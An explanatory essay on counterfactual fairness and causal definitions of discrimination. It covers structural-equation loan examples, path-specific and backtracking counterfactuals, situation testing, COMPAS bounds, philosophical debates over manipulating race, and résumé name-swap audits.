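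Kusner and colleagues compared two counterfactually fair models, Fair K and Fair Add, with a full model that used every variable and a model that left out race and sex. They measured root-mean-square error, which indicates the typical size of a mistake and gives extra weight to large ones. The errors were 0.873 for the full model, 0.894 for the model without race and sex, 0.929 for Fair K and 0.918 for Fair Add. Counterfactual fairness raised the error by about 5 or 6 per cent compared with the full model. But all four errors measure how well a model predicts first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues think are biased, so some of the lost accuracy may be accuracy in predicting that bias.

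To test whether the two ordinary models were counterfactually fair, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the model with K was true. They used it to generate grades and scores for students with their actual race and sex and then with a different one. Both models' predictions shifted when race changed, though less for the model that left out race and sex. Changing sex had almost no effect because the fitted equations linked it only very weakly to grades and LSAT scores. Kusner and colleagues anticipated the objection that their method was bound to do well on data generated from their own assumptions, and replied that researchers usually evaluate causal methods this way. The study gives an idea of how much predictive accuracy is lost by requiring fairness if the causal model is right, but it cannot show that the model is right.

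They were also frank that no study could fully show this. Structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable", they wrote, even with experimental data on every variable. The reason is the one that the money-management course illustrated: equations that fit the same data can disagree about individuals. In the loan example, suppose that U is spread symmetrically around zero among both women and men, and replace the original equation with these two:

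women's income = 40 + U

men's income = 50 − U.

The new equations leave the distribution of incomes within each group unchanged. But under them the applicant, whose U is 5, would have earned 45 as a man, and the lender would have refused her. They imply that whatever raises a woman's income above the average for women would lower it below the average for men if she were a man. Hardly anyone would believe this, but income data cannot rule it out.

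Some assumptions have testable consequences. If A and income fully determine U, and U has the same distribution in both groups, then a lender that decides by U must approve equal proportions of women and men, so unequal approval rates would refute the model. Kusner and colleagues recommend treating whatever remains after such checks as conjecture, open to revision. They also point to a method for making predictions approximately fair under several competing causal models at once.

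### Changing only some of the effects

Suppose that $6,000 of the $10,000 difference between men and women comes from wage discrimination (employers pay women less for the same work) and $4,000 comes from occupation (more men work in highly paid fields). One might hold that the lender should not pass on the effects of wage discrimination but may take people's occupations as they are. The applicant then keeps her occupation and receives a man's pay for it, which raises her income from $45,000 to $51,000, and the lender approves. If we instead change only her occupation, her income rises to $49,000, and the lender refuses.

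In a causal graph these are two paths from sex to income, one direct and one through occupation. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) distinguishes them in its notation. Let Y be income and W occupation. Then Y<sub>1,W₀</sub> is the income the applicant would have as a man in the occupation she has as a woman, which is 51. Y<sub>0,W₁</sub> is the income she would have as a woman in the occupation she would have as a man, which is 49. The direct effect on her income is 6 and the indirect effect is 4.

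Kusner and colleagues offer a version of their definition for cases where only some causal paths from the protected attribute are unfair. The analyst marks the unfair paths, changes the protected attribute, and holds all features that lie on none of those paths at their actual values. The prediction is fair only if it stays the same. Their example is adapted from admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where the university rejected a larger share of women than of men. In their version, women applied more often to the most competitive courses, but sex made no difference to admission among applicants to the same course. They judge the gap acceptable if applicants controlled their choice of course. If sex also affected admission directly, that path would be unfair, but the university could still use the choice of course.

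The graph cannot show whether a choice is free in the relevant sense. Alvarez and Ruggieri built an artificial set of loan applications in which women have lower salaries, and they suggest that such a gap could reflect women having been discouraged in the past from entering well-paid, male-dominated jobs. Kusner and colleagues would instead let free will override the cultural background of the applicants' choices. Someone who shares the first view will want to change the applicant's occupation along with her sex, while someone who shares the second will want to hold it fixed. In the loan example they would agree about her, since the lender approves at both $51,000 and $55,000. They would disagree about a woman who earns $43,000 and would earn $49,000 without the wage discrimination, $47,000 with the other occupation, and $53,000 with both changes. An auditor who examined each path separately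 would conclude that neither had affected the decision, although together they led to her rejection.

### Keeping the equations and changing the background

All of these calculations keep U at 5. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) note that if the background conditions and the laws together determine everything that happens, then nothing could have been different unless a law had failed or the background had been different. Lewis and Pearl alter the laws, Lewis by allowing a small violation and Pearl by replacing an equation. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every law and traces the change back to different background conditions.

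In one illustration, a court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if one of the riflemen had not shot. On Pearl's reading, we imagine that this rifleman disobeyed or that his rifle jammed. The other rifleman still shoots, so the prisoner still dies. On the backtracking reading, riflemen always obey, so the captain did not signal, the court did not order the execution, and the prisoner lives.

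Backtracking often gives more than one answer. von Kügelgen and colleagues work through a model with three equations:

X = U<sub>X</sub>,  Y = X + U<sub>Y</sub>,  Z = X + Y + U<sub>Z</sub>.

The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background values must be 1, 1 and −1. To find what Z would have been if Y had been 3, Pearl's method sets Y to 3, leaves X alone and gets Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Backtracking requires an explanation of why Y was 3. If U<sub>Y</sub> was 2, Z is again 3. If X was 2, Z is 4. If each was 1.5, Z is 3.5, and infinitely many other combinations are possible.

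To choose among them, the analyst must specify how likely each alternative background is, given the actual one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this probability distribution the backtracking conditional. If it is a normal distribution centred on the actual background values, the average answer is

Z = 3 + r / (1 + r),

where r is the variance that the analyst allows for U<sub>X</sub> divided by the variance allowed for U<sub>Y</sub>. When the two are equal, r is 1 and the answer is 3.5. Other choices of r can move it anywhere between 3 and 4.

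In the loan example, nothing in the equation causes A, so A can change without any change in U. The closest backtracking alternative is therefore the man who earns $55,000, as with Pearl's method. If we also require the man to earn $45,000, as she does, then 40 + 10 + U = 45, so U must be −5, and the lender refuses. If the equation is right, changing only the protected attribute in her file produces the file of a man whose other circumstances are worth $10,000 a year less than hers. Kusner and colleagues make a similar point about comparing people who have the same features but differ in the protected attribute. Such people generally have different backgrounds, so comparing them does not show how one individual would have fared in both situations.

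Von Kügelgen and colleagues regard backtracking as a complement to Pearl's method. They cite psychological experiments in which people were more likely to backtrack when asked what could have caused an imagined event, and mostly did not when asked about its effects. Backtracking requires less causal knowledge, because it uses only the values the variables take for each background. But it cannot distinguish a model in which X causes Y from one in which Y causes X, or one in which both have a common cause, if all three give the same values for every background. It is therefore poorly suited to finding out whether sex causes lower incomes.

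The 2022 paper mentions fairness only as a direction for future work. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) addressed it in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, partly because they doubt that a causal model can change a person's race in isolation. They leave the protected attribute as it is and ask what would explain a different outcome for the same person. In their example, an employer offers a job to anyone who belongs to the majority group or has the right qualifications, so only minority applicants need the qualifications to get the job.

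In the lender example, an analyst using this approach asks what would have had to be different for the applicant to get the loan as a woman. She would have needed a U of 10, while a man needs only a U of 0. The comparison reveals her disadvantage without requiring anyone to imagine her as a man. Bynum and colleagues define several standards of this kind. One requires that the ways a person could have obtained a given outcome have the same distribution as in the whole population. The lender fails this standard because every woman it approves has a U of at least 10, and many of the men it approves do not. The analyst still has to decide which characteristics a person could have changed. Bynum and colleagues also caution that a measure of qualifications may partly reflect access to resources.

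### Counterfactual situation testing

A comparison between one person and one imagined counterpart can depend on the accident of where the decision boundary lies. Alvarez and Ruggieri try to make the comparison more robust by looking at groups of real people. They start from situation testing, which compares two groups of people similar to a complainant. The control group contains the k people most similar to her who share her protected attribute, and in the ordinary method the test group contains the k most similar to her who do not.

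Alvarez and Ruggieri change only the test group. They use a structural causal model to calculate what the complainant's features would have been without the protected attribute, and select the k real people who are closest to that profile. They then calculate

Δp = p<sub>c</sub> − p<sub>t</sub>,

the share of refusals in the control group minus the share in the test group. A positive difference indicates possible discrimination, and a confidence interval shows whether chance could easily explain it.

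They tested the method on 5,000 artificial loan applications, 1,712 of them from women. The bank uses the rule from the earlier example, in which salary plus five times the balance must reach about $225,000. The equations reduce women's salaries by $15,000 on average and lower their balances. The counterfactual for one woman with a salary of $35,000 is a man with a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. He would score about $120,000, so the bank would refuse him too.

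With 15 people in each group, the ordinary method found 55 possible cases of discrimination and the counterfactual method found 288, including all 55. With 250 people in each group, they found 204 and 534. In the 233 cases that only the counterfactual method found with groups of 15, the bank had refused 92 per cent of the women in the control groups and 99 per cent of the men with similar finances, but only 5 per cent of the better-off men in the counterfactual test groups. The extra cases are therefore women whom the bank treated like men with similar finances, and who would have had more money as men.

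The 55 cases need a different explanation, because the bank's rule does not use sex and so treats men and women with identical finances the same. On average, the women in those control groups scored about $224,800, just below the pass mark, and the men in the ordinary test groups scored about $227,900. The nearest available men were slightly richer, which was enough to produce a difference in outcomes near the pass mark.

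Alvarez and Ruggieri also compared their method with counterfactual fairness, which identified 376 women whom the bank had refused but would have approved as men. When they added each woman and her counterpart to the groups of 15, their method found all of these cases and 44 more. They describe the 44 as discrimination by a model that is counterfactually fair to the woman. But in those cases the bank approved everyone in the test groups, including the woman's counterpart, and since she received the same decision as he did, it must have approved her too. The method had detected refusals of other women similar to her, which may well matter to a regulator but would be an odd basis for her own complaint.

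They then applied an invented admissions rule to the law-school data, using a causal model from Kusner and colleagues. With groups of 15, the ordinary method found 33 possible cases of race discrimination and the counterfactual method found 256. For sex, the numbers were 77 and 78, and the ordinary method found more statistically significant cases, 57 against 43. This fits the weak link between sex and grades in the earlier study. If changing a person's sex hardly changes their other features, it makes little difference whether the method holds those features fixed or lets them change.

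Changing race and sex separately can also give different results from changing them together. Alvarez and Ruggieri found 8 non-white women with possible discrimination on both grounds when they tested each ground separately, and 130 when they treated being a non-white woman as a single attribute. They report that EU law recognises only the first kind of claim.

A larger number of cases does not by itself show that a method is more accurate. The researchers knew the true equations for the artificial data because they had written them. For real data, they say there is no ground truth about the causal model, which they regard as a view for experts and the people affected to agree on.

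### Bounds on the effects in COMPAS scores

Some researchers assume a causal graph without specifying its equations. The data may then be compatible with many values for a counterfactual effect, so researchers can calculate only a range. Rho and colleagues developed a method of this kind and applied it to COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS overestimated the risk of black defendants more often than that of white defendants.

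Rho and colleagues reduced every variable to two values, for example African-American or not, and a risk score above 5 or not. An algorithm searched for causal graphs that could have produced the data, and the researchers used background knowledge to choose one. Their final graph has no path of arrows from race to the score, either directly or through the charge or prior offences. They therefore concluded that the direct and indirect effects of race were zero "by the graphical structure", and that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race.

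Rho and colleagues' choice of graph determined that conclusion. Earlier in the paper, they illustrate their concepts with a graph in which race does affect a defendant's criminal record, because a judge may treat the same act more strictly when the defendant belongs to a certain race. If they had included an arrow from race to criminal record in their analysis of COMPAS, the effect of race could have been nonzero. They acknowledge that another search algorithm might have produced a somewhat different graph.

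African-American defendants were in fact more likely to receive a high score, by 25.4 percentage points. Since the graph allowed no causal effect, the method attributed the whole gap to unobserved common causes of race and the score, such as where people live. The range for this "spurious effect" was 23.5 to 27.7 points. Rho and colleagues describe it as the increase in a person's chance of a high score if that person had been African-American. Their formula measures something else:

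P(Y<sub>a₀</sub> = y | A = a₁) − P(Y<sub>a₀</sub> = y | A = a₀).

Both terms set race to the same value, a₀, but they describe different groups of people. The result is therefore a difference between two groups and does not answer a question about one defendant. The researchers argue that this difference can still be unfair, because an algorithm may infer something like a person's postcode and use it against African-Americans.

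For sex, the graph did contain a path to the score through the charge and prior offences. The range for this indirect effect ran from −5.8 to +17.4 points, so being male might lower or raise the chance of a high score. For a woman facing a misdemeanour charge with at most two prior offences, being male would have raised the chance by 7.9 to 47.4 points. For a woman facing a felony charge with more than two, it would have lowered the chance by 2.0 to 40.8 points. For the other two combinations of charge and record, the range included zero. These wide ranges show how little the data can establish without further assumptions about the equations.

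### Which question each choice answers

The table lists the questions that one can ask about the woman who earns $45,000.

| Question | What stays fixed | Income (thousands) | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the lender approve the same file if it said "male"? | Income | 45 | Refuse |
| Would it have approved her if she had been a man, with all the effects on her income? | U | 55 | Approve |
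| Would it have approved her if employers had paid her like a man in her occupation? | U and occupation | 51 | Approve |
| Would it have approved her if she had worked in the occupation she would have had as a man, at a woman's pay? | U and wage discrimination | 49 | Refuse |
| If a man had earned the same, what would his other circumstances have been, and would the lender have approved him? | The equation and income | 45, with U = −5 | Refuse |
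| What would she have needed to get the loan as a woman? | The equation and her sex | 50, with U = 10 | Approve |

Changing only the sex recorded in a loan applicant's file is the right way to test whether the lender treats men and women with the same income differently. But any lender that ignores sex would pass this test, however much its decisions disadvantage women because of the pay gap.

Recomputing her income shows whether she lost the loan because of that gap. It does not show that the lender caused the gap or has a duty to correct for it. Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore designed their method with indirect discrimination in EU law in mind, where an apparently neutral practice can be unlawful because it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The two questions about separate paths are useful to people who already have a view about which causes of the gap a lender should disregard,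 and people with different views can get opposite answers.

The backtracking questions are useful for diagnosis and recourse. They can show that a woman needs better circumstances than a man to get the same loan, but not whether her sex caused the refusal. An expert who tells a court that sex "made no difference" to the lender's decision could be correct on three of the six rows of this table, so the court would need to ask which facts the expert held fixed.

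## Whether a person's race or sex can be changed on its own

In the loan example, changing the applicant's sex only required changing A from 0 to 1. Some statisticians, legal scholars and philosophers doubt that this change corresponds to anything in the world. Their arguments mostly concern race, and one hiring decision is enough to compare them. Suppose Andre, who is black, applies for a job as an office manager. His résumé gives his name, an address in a mostly black neighbourhood, a diploma from the local high school and four years of office work. The recruiter reads it and does not invite him to an interview. The counterfactual question is whether she would have invited him if he had been white.

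### No manipulation at the moment of decision

Statisticians commonly define the effect of a treatment as the difference between two outcomes for the same person. If Y<sub>t</sub>(u) is what happens to person u with the treatment and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) is what happens without it, the effect is

Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u).

The definition assumes that either outcome could have happened to the same person. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) recounts the statistician Paul Holland's 1986 argument that race does not meet this condition. A patient can take a drug or go without it, but if a person's race changed, Holland wrote, the person would "no longer be the same unit". The slogan for this view is "no causation without manipulation".

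Another difficulty is that Andre has been black since birth, so his race may have influenced his schooling, address and work experience. Holding these fixed leaves out any effect his race had through them, but letting them vary mixes the recruiter's conduct with everything that happened to Andre before she saw his name. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking how many people would have ridden the Washington metro if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in January 2017. We cannot change only the person taking the oath, because the campaign would have had to go differently too.

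Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour defend the opposite view in *Race and Sex Are Causes* (2014). Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, place them among the scholars who think the practical and ethical obstacles to changing a person's race do not matter, because it is enough to imagine an intervention that sets race to another value. Weinberger (2023) draws a parallel with smoking in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. No ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but it is clear what the experiment would look like.

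This reply keeps race among the possible causes of Andre's rejection, but it does not specify which white Andre to imagine. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi describes a fictional experiment that changes a child's race by altering its genes before birth. A man with that history might have grown up in another district and never applied to this company, and a court hearing Andre's complaint would not be asking about him. Weinberger adds that the important question is whether race can vary while Andre's other characteristics stay the same, and that it matters little whether he would still be Andre. If everything about him changed with his race, we could not tell whether race caused the rejection or only indicated that he was the kind of applicant the recruiter would have rejected anyway.

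### Changing what the recruiter perceives

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the decision-maker instead of the applicant. The treatment is then the recruiter's perception of Andre's race, which an experimenter can control by varying the name on the résumé. This perception forms at a definite time, when she sees his name. Andre's schooling and work experience were settled before then, so the researcher can hold them fixed without hiding any effect of her perception.

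Many people also find this a fair way to assign responsibility, because the company answers for its own decision and not for the history of American schools. But the experiment doesn't measure the effects of that history. If segregation gave Andre a worse school and the recruiter rejects everyone from that school, the experiment shows no effect of race. Greiner and Rubin acknowledged that their approach depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

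The timing of the perception also matters. In a 2015 case about a sheriff's office in North Carolina, an expert for the US government analysed 20,059 forms that deputies had filled in after traffic stops. The judge complained that the expert had not adjusted for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the deputies. Kohler-Hausmann points out that adjusting for behaviour would be risky under Greiner and Rubin's approach, because a deputy who has already seen that a driver is Latino may judge the same behaviour more harshly. Similarly, if Andre had reached the interview and the recruiter had written "poor attitude" in her notes, a researcher could not safely treat the note as a fact about Andre independent of his race.

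Weinberger thinks the proposal requires some unnecessary details. If five people decided on Andre's application, we can find out whether they discriminated without knowing which of them noticed his race, or when. Perception also cannot replace race in every causal model, because what the recruiter perceives today cannot explain why Andre went to a poor school 15 years ago.

### Race as a set of social relations

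Kohler-Hausmann thinks the debate about manipulation misses the main problem. Like most social scientists, she holds that race is a social construction. Slavery, immigration law, segregation and other practices divided people into groups, attached meanings to them, and made certain physical features the signs of membership. On this view, we could not remove Andre's race and leave the rest of him as he was. She compares the attempt to measuring the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay after removing each country's history, institutions, culture and language, which would leave nothing to measure.

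A researcher who wants to show the recruiter a white applicant otherwise identical to Andre soon meets this problem. The researcher could give both applicants a diploma from Andre's school. But because segregation has left large differences between schools in black and white neighbourhoods, the recruiter may read the same diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. If both diplomas come from a well-known and mostly white school, the black applicant is unusual. Some cities have hardly any integrated schools, which might seem the neutral choice. Kohler-Hausmann argues that each option relies on knowledge of how race works and on a judgement about which comparison is fair.

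Her title refers to *White Like Me*, a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which the black comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes out in New York. A shopkeeper gives him a newspaper for free, and a banker lends him $50,000 without collateral, credit history or identification. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that, without the make-up, Murphy would have had to pay for the newspaper, but she denies that this counterfactual is what makes the shopkeeper's conduct discrimination. A shopkeeper who gave free newspapers only to people without freckles would satisfy a counterfactual of the same form, but we would just think him odd.

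Kohler-Hausmann concludes that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for a concept that both describes and evaluates. Chivalry is another example, because calling an act chivalrous requires knowing a good deal about a society's customs and also expresses a view of the act. She defines discrimination as an action or practice that acts on or reproduces an aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Applying this definition takes an account of what the category is and a theory of what fairness requires, and she deliberately supplies neither.

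An example about sex shows why she thinks both are necessary. A man and a woman apply for a job with identical résumés, wearing identical skirts, and the employer prefers the woman. Only their sex differs, but a skirt does not mean the same thing on a man as on a woman. Whether the employer has discriminated against the man depends on what we think workplaces should be allowed to expect people to wear.

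Kohler-Hausmann also worries about how courts use the counterfactual model. In a series of sting operations in New York, federal agents recruited people to rob fictitious drug stash houses. None of the 95 defendants in 18 such cases was white. One judge refused to order the government to disclose how it had chosen its targets, partly because the defendants could not identify a comparable white person whom agents had left alone after that person told an informant about robbing drug dealers. Kohler-Hausmann, who submitted an expert report in that case, argues that requiring a matching white person can defeat a claim where racial inequality is greatest, because such people are hard to find there.

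The freckles example explains why the law protects people from racial discrimination and not from every irrational dislike, but it does not show that a counterfactual test fails once a society has decided to give that protection. Weinberger makes this reply using Kohler-Hausmann's own example of an imaginary island, where ordinary people step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks. An anthropologist who put a cape on a commoner would learn whether pedestrians treat Royals differently, though not why Royals have their privileges. Likewise, if the recruiter would have rejected Andre whatever his race, that weakens his claim that she rejected him because of it.

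### Whether perception can be separated either

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) extend the objection to Greiner and Rubin's proposal by asking what people perceive when they perceive race. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches, who shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a small stick. If she has a flat hat and no warts, they see a woman talking to herself and moving a branch. If she has a pointed hat and warts, they see a witch casting a spell with a wand. The hat and warts change what they think she is doing, so it would be misleading to say they saw the same action and added the belief that she was a witch.

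Psychological experiments suggest that race can work like this. In a 1996 paper cited by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard report that people are more likely to regard a push as violent if they think the person pushing is black. Other features can also influence which race people perceive. In a 2011 study by Jonathan Freeman and colleagues, people were more likely to categorise someone as white if the person wore high-status clothes.

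The usual notation for the effect of perceived race compares Y(D = b, X = x) with Y(D = w, X = x), where D is the perceived race, black or white, and X is everything else in the file. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the same x can mean different things to the reader depending on the person's race, and they would write bx and wx instead. A prosecutor who knows that black people face a higher risk of arrest may be surprised that a black suspect has no previous arrests, but not that a white suspect has none. Similarly, the recruiter would expect a black applicant to have Andre's address but would be surprised if a white applicant had it.

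A defender of the perception proposal can accept most of this. If the recruiter thinks less of a diploma because of the name above it, that is one way her perception of race affects her decision, and an experiment that varies the name will include it. The problem arises when researchers try to remove such inferences, for example by adding details about the school's quality, and still describe the result as the whole effect of perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state which perceptions they count as part of race, and which of those they think a decision-maker may fairly act on. They do not say that experiments on discrimination are impossible.

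### Components, signals and abstraction

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", a collection of elements such as name, neighbourhood and dialect. Nobody can swap the whole bundle, but an experimenter can replace one stick. Suppose that companies like this one invite 10 per cent of applicants with Andre's résumé. The rate rises to 15 per cent with a name more common among white people, to 12 per cent with an address in a white neighbourhood, and to 20 per cent with a diploma from a mostly white school. If all three change together, it is 30 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

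Each of these effects can be measured without assuming that race is biological, but there is no longer a single effect of race. The effects of changing the parts separately add up to 17 percentage points, while changing them together has an effect of 20. Sen and Wasow do not say which parts belong in the bundle or how they fit together. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that a part keeps the same effect when the others change, because each gets its meaning from the whole. Weinberger objects that calling a name a part of race does not explain why experimenters choose a replacement that signals a different race to recruiters.

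Weinberger therefore treats the name as a signal of race. The experimenter changes the name from one that goes with Andre's actual race to the one he would probably have had if he were white, and sees whether the recruiter's decision changes. Weinberger calls this "signal manipulation". Andre remains black throughout, but the name is chosen as if it still depended on race. In an ordinary randomised experiment, by contrast, the treatment no longer depends on anything about the person. If résumés generally carried random names, recruiters could not infer race from them.

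Weinberger compares this to the market for paintings. Buyers pay far more for an original than for a near-perfect forgery, and this preference is a social fact. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to measure the effect on the price, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and watch the bids fall. Authenticity is still more than a label in a catalogue. Similarly, race can be socially constructed and still be more than its signs. It follows that a white applicant whom an employer rejects after mistaking him for black has not suffered racial discrimination, a conclusion Weinberger admits is potentially controversial. Under the perception proposal, he and Andre have received the same treatment.

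The idea also covers studies in which nobody alters a signal directly. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway (2006) compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night. They assumed that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark, so a larger disparity by day would suggest that race influenced whom they stopped.

Signal manipulation works best when there are few signals. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a version in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, with the same words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. Perhaps he should have smiled less, as a male politician would, but then he might also have needed a different voice, different jokes and a different way of interrupting. Weinberger accepts that when the list of signals to change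 has no end, the causal question no longer has a clear meaning. If the recruiter had met Andre and disliked a joke he made, it would be hard to say what joke a white Andre should have made. The method also doesn't show how to separate race from social class, because whoever chooses the name has to draw that distinction beforehand.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, doubt that Weinberger has answered Kohler-Hausmann. To vary the signals separately from race, one has to count Andre's school, neighbourhood and social position as signs of his race and not as parts of it. This leaves little more to race than appearance and ancestry, but those who raised the objection think race is much more than that.

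Mossé and colleagues base their own solution on the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, it is true both that it pecked because the object was crimson and that it pecked because the object was red. But the two colours do not belong in the same causal model, because nobody can change an object from red to blue while leaving it crimson. Causal models require "modularity", which means that one can intervene on each variable without thereby intervening on the others. They therefore use two models, one with shades and one with broad colours, and a rule called an alignment that assigns each shade to a colour. The alignment is "causally consistent" if changing the shade and then translating it into a colour gives the same result as translating first and then changing the colour. It is consistent for the bird because any change from a red shade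 to a blue one stops the pecking.

In Andre's case, the detailed model contains details such as his name, school, address and ancestry, and the broader model contains his race. Changing his race means changing those details in some way that puts him in a different racial category. This lets researchers say that race itself caused the rejection while agreeing with Kohler-Hausmann that these details partly make up his race, because they no longer need a version of Andre whose race changes while all these details stay the same.

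But consistency is a strict condition. In the invented figures, changing the name adds 5 percentage points and changing the school adds 10. If either change is enough to alter the race that the résumé suggests, "the effect of race" is both 5 and 10 points, so the alignment is not consistent. Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency and some way of combining the different effects, but they accept that the choice depends partly on what we think is important about discrimination. They also leave open whether any plausible alignment works even approximately across many settings.

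### Which theory of race the question needs

According to Kasirzadeh and Smart, someone who asks whether the bank would have lent to Nora if she had not been Latina has already relied on some theory of what race is. They consider three theories. Biological essentialists think that inherited features divide humanity into a few natural groups. Sceptics think that there are no races. Social constructivists think that history and power created races, and some, such as the philosopher Sally Haslanger, keep the concept to fight injustice.

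Kasirzadeh and Smart then argue by elimination. Sceptics about race hold that Nora has no race to change. For constructivists, race is part of the struggle against injustice and arguably cannot vary apart from it. The remaining theory, the biological one, treats race as an attribute of the body that one could imagine replacing, but Kasirzadeh and Smart call this theory scientifically outdated.

The argument's step about constructivism is weak. Testing whether a bank refuses Latina applicants because of their race seems to serve the purpose for which Haslanger wants to keep the concept of race. Weinberger's example of the paintings also suggests that a counterfactual about a social status can make sense even if the status has no biological basis. The argument is stronger against an analyst who adds a race column to a dataset without asking what it represents.

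In their work on counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues defended treating race as a cause. They argued that researchers can intervene on a particular aspect of race, such as how others perceive it, so a question about changing race can stand for several narrower questions. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no single agreed perception of race, so the analyst still has to specify what people are supposed to perceive.

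The narrower reading also fits experiments better than counterfactual fairness. An experimenter can change how the recruiter perceives Andre. But counterfactual fairness also requires recomputing everything his race has caused, and changing the recruiter's perception today would not change Andre's diploma. To change that too, the analyst would have to imagine that teachers, landlords and earlier employers had also perceived him differently.

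Kasirzadeh and Smart offer a checklist of ten assumptions that analysts should state before using a counterfactual of this kind. The table applies the checklist to Andre.

| Assumption | Question to answer |
|---|---|
| Ontological perspective | What is race? |
| Ontological choice | Which theory of race do we adopt, and why? |
| Ontological knowledge | Whom do we consult about it? |
| Semantic choice | Do we use possible worlds or a causal model, and why? |
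| Evaluation reliability | Would the other method give a different answer about Andre? |
| Similarity choice | What do we sacrifice by choosing worlds in which only his race is different? |
| Comparison criteria | What justifies keeping almost everything else about him fixed, and what does that mean socially? |
| Idealization | What do we leave out when we turn his race into a variable? |
| Context | How does race work in the world, and does this conflict with changing it on its own? |
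| Ethical and social harm | Could our theory of race hinder the fight against racial injustice? |

Two careful analysts could complete this list and still disagree about Andre, because the list has no rule for choosing among the answers. But a court could see where they disagree, which it could not do if each reported only an "effect of race".

### What race is and what discrimination is

In 2001 Pearl turned the judges' question in *Carson* into a definition of the direct effect of race on hiring, which is the change in the decision when race changes and everything else stays the same. In *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena* (2026), Hu argues that no definition of this kind can identify discrimination without moral judgements. The paper is a very rough workshop draft that Hu asked readers not to cite or quote without permission, and the argument may change.

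Hu presents a dilemma about changing a person's race while holding everything else fixed. Suppose we do not say what "everything else" includes. If the recruiter rejected Andre because she distrusts black people, then her distrust of him, as a step between his race and her decision, is one of the things we hold fixed. His race then has no effect on the decision, and the rejection no longer counts as discrimination. To avoid this result, we have to say what belongs to the effect of race and what does not.

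Hu thinks this choice cannot be purely factual either. If the company mostly hires people its employees recommend, and most employees are white and have white friends, then Andre's lack of a recommendation could be one of the ways race affects hiring, or a separate matter that a fair comparison should hold fixed. We can't settle this with data on who knows whom, because the answer depends partly on which sources of racial inequality we think are significant and whom we hold responsible for them.

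The dilemma is a good reason to distrust an expert who claims to have measured discrimination without choosing what to hold fixed. Once that choice is made, though, the measurement has a factual answer. Two experts who agree to hold recommendations fixed can be right or wrong about how often the company would have invited a white applicant.

Several of the disputes about Andre are metaphysical, such as whether his school is part of his race, an effect of it or a sign of it. People can disagree about this and still draw the same conclusion from an experiment. Sen and Wasow, Weinberger, and Mossé and colleagues describe changing an applicant's name in three different ways, but all of them think it can reveal discrimination. Even Kohler-Hausmann agrees, though she thinks it does so because most people believe that applicants with the same résumé deserve the same response, not because the experiment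 has isolated race.

People who agree about the counterfactual can still disagree about whether there was discrimination. In the lawsuit over admissions at Harvard, an expert for the plaintiffs considered a male Asian-American applicant who was not disadvantaged and had a 25 per cent chance of admission. The expert estimated that his chance would have been more than 36 per cent if Harvard had treated him as white, more than 75 per cent as Hispanic and more than 95 per cent as African-American. Kohler-Hausmann observes that one could accept every figure and still ask whether the policy was wrongful discrimination. Supporters and opponents of affirmative action disagree about what universities owe to members of different groups, and a better theory of what race is would not settle that disagreement.

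The same is true if the recruiter rejected Andre because of his school. We could use a theory of race to determine whether the school is part of what makes him black. To judge whether the company wronged him, we would also have to decide whether employers may prefer graduates of better schools when segregation has helped determine who attends them.

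## Tests that swap the name on an application

An experimenter can find out how a recruiter reacts to Andre's name without settling what race is. The experimenter writes a résumé that suits the vacancy and lists names common among white people and names common among black people, then puts a randomly drawn name on the résumé. The experimenter sends it, notes whether the employer calls back, and repeats this for many other vacancies. Because the draw is random, the two sets of résumés are equally good on average, and any gap in callbacks too large to be due to chance must come from the names.

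The test is meant to show whether a given decision-maker, looking at a given file at a given moment, would have responded differently to another name. With human recruiters, researchers usually average responses over many employers, because anyone who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious. A language model does not retain the first version unless someone shows it again, so a researcher can submit both and compare the answers for each pair.

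Like any test of perceived race, this one doesn't measure how Andre's race affected his schooling and career before he applied. It also ends at the callback, before any interview, offer or pay negotiation.

### Experiments on employers

The best-known experiment of this kind is Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés that carried distinctively black or white names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that employers called back roughly 6.5 per cent of the applicants with black names, and that the rate for white names was about 3.2 percentage points higher, at 9.7 per cent, or half as high again.

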